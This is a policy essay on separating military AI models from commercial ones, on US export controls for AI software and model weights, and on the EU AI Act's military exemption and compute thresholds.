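Militaries already separate parts of their AI systems from commercial ones. For example, according to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps the military's data in a separate environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data. This protects the data, but the military still depends on a commercial model.

| Arrangement | What is separate | What is still commercial |
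|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Mil | User data and the environment that holds it | The underlying model and its training |
| gpt-oss on military computers | Hosting, user data and the choice of version | The weights and their training |
| gpt-oss fine-tuned for the military | All of the above, plus the later training | The starting weights and the data behind them |
| A military model trained from scratch | Potentially everything | Any commercial models that help write or grade its training data |

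Only the last arrangement would fully meet the concerns of Khlaaf and colleagues, and finding enough data for it would be difficult. A company called EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million military records. Even if each record were 1,000 tokens long, that would make 1.6 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, and gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters:

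21 billion × 20 = 420 billion tokens

That is more than 260 times as much text. The developers could add books and other public text, but they would have to record where it came from and remove personal information. They could also use classified reports, but a model trained on them might reveal secrets to users without clearance, so the military might need several models for different levels of secrecy.

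Training a military model would require a secure computing center and engineers with clearances. Cost estimates vary widely. Grogan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million and that models then in development would cost about $1 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for less than $6 million. Such figures often leave out salaries and earlier experiments. The Pentagon could afford to train one model even at the highest estimate, but it would have to keep spending to keep up with commercial models.

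### Military models built on commercial ones

Existing defense models mostly avoid this expense by starting from a commercial model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that EdgeRunner AI made from gpt-oss-20b. The model runs without a network connection, which matters because an enemy may destroy a data center or jam the link to it. The company turned military documents and websites into questions and answers, then trained the model on them.

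EdgeRunner AI compared its model EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then one of the best available, on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. It ran each set at three reasoning levels. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

The result is impressive for such a small model, but a tie does not prove that two models are equally good. On the cyber test, which had only 142 questions, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate at the medium setting was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, and this counted as a tie because the difference could have been due to chance. On battlefield medicine at the highest setting, it clearly lost, with an error rate about 69 percent higher. The company wrote or commissioned the tests and keeps them secret, although it offers to let military staff audit them. The tests measure knowledge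 of military doctrine, which is easier to check than the quality of an attack plan.

EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on gpt-oss, is not fully separate from other models. Language models wrote and checked the questions and answers in its training data, and a model built on Llama graded its tests. An enemy who had compromised one of these models could have affected EdgeRunner's training or test results without tampering with gpt-oss. Scale AI's version of Llama, China's ChatBIT and Anthropic's Claude Gov also began as general-purpose models.

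*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a military version of gpt-oss modified to refuse far less often, and calls for closed military models with deeper specialized training. Such training would make a model better suited to soldiers but would not reveal where its original training data came from.

### Objections to separation

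One objection is that a purely military model would lack the general ability that makes commercial models attractive. An officer may need to translate a letter, fix a spreadsheet and plan a supply route in the same morning. EdgeRunner 20B kept most of gpt-oss's general skills, but it had those skills before its military training. A small model trained from scratch on manuals would probably be much less versatile.

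The best reply is to separate only the most dangerous work. The military could use commercial models for paperwork and require a model of traceable origin for anything that helps choose targets. Officials already make a rough distinction like this. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Pentagon officials did not want to use models on GenAI.mil for combat. But that preference won't stop an officer from asking for help with a strike, and Maven has used commercial models on classified networks.

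A second difficulty is that a strict rule against commercial origins would exclude nearly every defense model described here. Khlaaf and colleagues could answer that this shows how far the problem has spread. A cheaper compromise would be to start from a model whose developer had published its training data and methods. Open weights alone are not enough. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, made this point about Muse Glimmer, noting that Meta released the weights but not the training data or code.

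Critics can also object that rivals will keep using commercial models whatever the United States does. William Hannas of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Pomfret and Pang there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Clegg argues that other countries are racing to build open models too, so America should make its own the global standard. In August 2026, an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) likewise urged the United States to lead in open-weight AI.

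The availability of open-weight models is a good objection to separation as a way of stopping the spread of military AI, but a weaker one to separation as a security measure. An army can protect its own systems without its rivals' agreement. If a rival builds on Llama, American researchers can look for weaknesses in it as easily as Chinese researchers can. The main drawback of separation is delay. A traceable model that is a year behind might be worth using to select targets, where an error can kill people, but not to defend a network against an attacker with a newer model.

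### Controls after release

Once a model's weights are public, governments can still try to control the data people add to it. A 2024 executive order restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain countries. Khlaaf and colleagues want to extend such restrictions to models trained on that data. That extension could make it harder for a foreign army to track Americans, but it would not have stopped ChatBIT, because China's army can write its own military dialogues.

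Hardware controls are better at limiting the scale of use than at stopping it. Most of gpt-oss-20b's 21 billion parameters take up about half a byte each, so together they need only around 10.5 gigabytes. Microsoft says the model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and that gpt-oss-120b needs a single H100, a powerful data-center chip. No government could realistically keep track of every computer that can run the smaller model. But an army that wanted to train a frontier model, or run thousands of copies of a model to analyze a whole country's phone calls, would need far more chips, and suppliers or governments would have a better chance of noticing.

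The remaining option is to regulate what users do. The law of war, and any ban on domestic surveillance that Congress passes, would cover the use of gpt-oss as well as ChatGPT. There is much less to rely on internationally. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) found that international forums on AI paid too little attention to military uses of open-source models.

Enforcement is also harder within a country when the military runs the model itself. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice an officer using a hosted model to profile Americans, but nobody at the company would see the same request to gpt-oss. That makes outside access to the military's logs more important.

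## Export controls and the EU AI Act

Governments can also regulate AI when it is sold or exported. The United States has tried two ways of deciding which AI software needs an export license. A 2020 rule defined a narrow tool by its function, and a 2025 rule identified general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act also uses computation to identify the most powerful models, but it exempts systems that are only for military use.

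### The 2020 rule on satellite imagery

In January 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports of one kind of software for analyzing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied to software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that recognizes objects in images. The software had to do all of the following:

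- let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on screen, to produce examples of what to look for
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find more of the same objects

Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, and officials judged each application individually.

Requiring all four functions made the rule clear but easy to avoid. A program that trained a different type of network was exempt, even if it found trucks just as well. A rule covering any software that finds vehicles in satellite images would have closed that gap, but also restricted a lot of ordinary mapping software.

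The control was set to last a year, with two possible one-year extensions while the government asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country export group, to adopt the same control. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran until January 6, 2023. In August 2026, the bureau's *The Commerce Control List* still showed that date and no later extension, so the control has almost certainly lapsed.

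### "Specially designed"

The 2020 rule covered only software that was "specially designed" for its task, a term used throughout American export law. The main test, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, is whether development gave an item "properties peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the performance levels" or functions in the rule. The rule did not cover software that could train a network on satellite images unless someone had developed it for that purpose.

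Exporters apply the definition in two stages, informally called "catch" and "release". They first check whether the item meets either the main test or a second test for parts and software used with a controlled product. If it does, they check whether an exception releases it. One exception covers software that its maker developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

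Export controls are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A language model's ability to help with satellite images comes from the same training as its ability to write a poem, so none of its properties is "peculiarly" responsible for either. Even if an official disagreed, the developer could easily claim the exception for general-purpose software.

This rule makes sense for a bolt that fits both a fighter jet and a tractor, but it works less well for a product that can make the controlled item. Someone abroad could download an open-weight coding model and ask it to write a program with all four functions in the 2020 rule. The program would meet that rule's definition, but nobody would have exported it.

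### Algorithms, data and models

Other countries' export rules have the same difficulty. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how the international standards apply to AI. The standards generally control software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. They control technical information, which could include training data and trained models, only if it is "required" to reach the performance levels on the list. They usually exempt software and information in the public domain.

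Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. A basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it will rarely meet the tests. Raw data also reveals little about purpose until it is labelled. If every type of tank is marked in a million photographs of roads, for example, the photographs are probably for a military detector. Many arms manufacturers commission their own data, which makes the purpose of a narrow system easier to establish. There are fewer signs of purpose in off-the-shelf general models, and Brockmann thinks controls could not cover all of them without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

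Countries also have "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted products exported for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls suit general-purpose models better because they don't depend on the developer's intended use. But officials have to find out about the transfer, and a file can cross a border without passing through customs. Brockmann notes that proving a violation may take a forensic audit of the exporter's computers, and that some researchers may not realize they are exporters.

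Governments also have not agreed which military uses of AI are unacceptable. An official who suspects that a model will help make a biological weapon can cite a treaty when refusing a license, but no comparable agreement covers AI for choosing targets. Brockmann wants governments to say which uses should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. Brockmann also suggests adding sensitive products, such as facial recognition systems, to the control lists. The first two proposals would do more to control general-purpose models, since a new list entry would again mostly cover narrow systems.

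### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The new entry, 4E091, covered any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, regardless of its purpose. President Biden's 2023 order used the same number as its main reporting threshold.

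The entry explains how to count the operations for a simple network. If the network has *N* weights, processing one piece of training data takes about 2*N* operations, and working out how to correct the weights takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* pieces therefore takes 6*ND* operations. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

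That is less than a fifth of the threshold. But developers often train models partly on text that another model wrote. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. If these came to 9 × 10²⁵, the total would be at least 1.08 × 10²⁶, and the rule would apply. This was a good way to stop a company from avoiding the rule by using a large model to teach a smaller one.

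The rule exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. An American company would therefore have needed permission to send its weights to a hospital in an embargoed country, but could have published them for anyone to download, including that country's army. Open weights were exempted for a practical reason, since controlling a file that anyone can download achieves very little.

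The entry also covered only model weights, so it did not apply when a foreign customer sent questions to a hosted model and received only answers. Foreign companies that rented American computers to train a model were a separate concern. In the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud providers to treat some requests to help train such large models as a warning sign.

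### What applies in late 2026

The 2025 rule took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement "in the future". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the bureau told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The guidance issued with the announcement covered chips, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that it did not address model weights.

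The announcement did not remove the regulation, however. After a GAO ruling on the announcement, the law firm Pillsbury described the rule as still in effect and warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case. Entry 4E091, which controls model weights, was still on the Commerce Control List in mid-August 2026, although officials had said they would not enforce it.

An American exporter of AI software now has to work through these questions:

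1. Does the software appear on the separate list of military items? Software for a missile seeker normally does, and stricter arms-export rules then apply.
2. If not, does it match an entry on the Commerce Control List? The entry for the satellite-imagery tool has apparently lapsed, and the one for large closed models is unenforced.
3. If no entry applies, is there a problem with the destination, the buyer or the intended use? Any of these can still make a license necessary.

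The third question now matters most for both the satellite-imagery tool and a general-purpose model. Software made for a weapon is still under much tighter control than a chatbot that could help plan an attack with that weapon. Officials can also act against particular models, as they did in June 2026 with the order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The EU's duties on model developers

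The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models separately from the systems that people build with them. Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are generally excused from the first two duties.

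More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. All of these duties also apply to developers of open-source models above the threshold.

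The EU threshold is only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. The American entry gave officials no way to add a dangerous model below 10²⁶.

The duties on model developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

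The 2026 amendments mainly delay another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and emergency healthcare. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone many of them until December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

### One model, a hospital and an army

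The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armed forces.

Suppose a company sells the earlier calculation's 200-billion-weight model in the EU. Training it took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. A hospital uses the model in a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act classes as high-risk. An army uses the same model in a tool that ranks targets.

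| Duty | Hospital's tool | Army's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer documents the model and summarizes its training data | Applies | Survives, because the model is also on the civilian market |
| Model developer tests for systemic risks, protects the model and reports serious incidents | Applies | Survives for the shared model, but the developer may never learn of incidents in classified work |
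| Tool's maker manages its risks, builds in logging and allows for human oversight | Applies from December 2027 | Exempt |
| Tool's user follows the instructions and assigns trained people to supervise it | Applies from December 2027 | Exempt |

The army benefits from the developer's tests, but those tests may not cover choosing targets. The Act does not require anybody to measure how often the army's tool ranks a school as a military depot. Any such duty has to come from national law, the law of war or the army's own rules.

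The word "exclusively" also matters. If army doctors used the targeting platform to rank injured civilians after an earthquake, or the police borrowed it to look for suspects, that use would come under the Act.

It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the company trains a separate version and sells it only to the army, because the exemption refers to AI systems while the developer's duties concern models. A court would probably still exempt the military version, since the EU leaves national security to its member states.

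Because of the exemption, the Act requires no safeguards for a narrow targeting system made only for armies. A general-purpose model sold to an army still has some civilian safeguards, even if it is less dangerous than the targeting system. Whether safeguards apply depends on whether the product also has civilian buyers, and has little to do with its military risk.

### Computation as a measure of ability

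Regulators like computation thresholds because developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins. But these thresholds are useful only if training computation corresponds to what models can do. Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

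According to Anthropic, the 2025 US export rule would not have covered some frontier models unless its method of counting data from other models put them over its threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold is one-tenth as high and may cover them.

That lower threshold could become outdated too. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the time it takes for the computation behind a given level of ability to fall tenfold is:

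ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would have taken about 10²⁵ by the spring of 2026. This estimate is rough and may not hold for every ability, but it suggests that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that it would then cover more and more harmless models. The Commission can change its threshold.

The American rule's threshold could have moved in the wrong direction. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so its effective threshold would have risen above 10²⁶ as developers released larger open models. The entry also stated that this higher threshold should not fall when algorithms improved.

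Training compute can still help regulators decide which developers to examine first, because few companies can afford to train very large models. The EU uses it roughly this way, as a first filter that other evidence can override. But it is a poor guide to military danger, because a small program that only recommends people to attack can contribute to thousands of deaths.

### Regulating uses instead of models

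In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that rules should generally follow a system's use and its effects. They agree that general-purpose models differ from narrow systems, but conclude that this makes the models a poor target for regulation. Tools for hiring and for credit scoring raise similar concerns about fairness, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents or software, which all carry different dangers. Regulators who want one rule for the whole model must base it on technical features such as its size, and the result, they write, is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

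Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA. Some seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which the rules did not cover. The resulting crops could be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

They would still allow technical rules under three conditions: rules on use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with biological weapons might qualify, because waiting until someone misuses a model could be disastrous. They also don't excuse developers, who keep control of the main components and, because there are few of them, greatly influence everyone who builds on their models.

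Their approach works well for the hospital, because existing health regulators can check whether a tool ranks patients correctly, whatever model it runs on. It is harder to apply to the army, because the AI Act exempts the use that matters most and outsiders may not know about it. Wang and colleagues could fairly reply that this gap calls for a law on targeting, and that limiting the model's size would not fill it. Senator Gillibrand's June bill, which would require approval for each high-consequence military use, is closer to what they have in mind.

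They also propose a way to identify where new rules are needed. Regulators would trace the steps between a harmful intention and the harm, identify the obstacles that existing laws rely on, and ask whether AI removes them. Controls on materials and laboratories remain useful against biological weapons, but AI removes the need for the labor that used to limit mass surveillance. Legislators could respond by limiting how many people an agency may profile without a warrant, whatever tool it uses.
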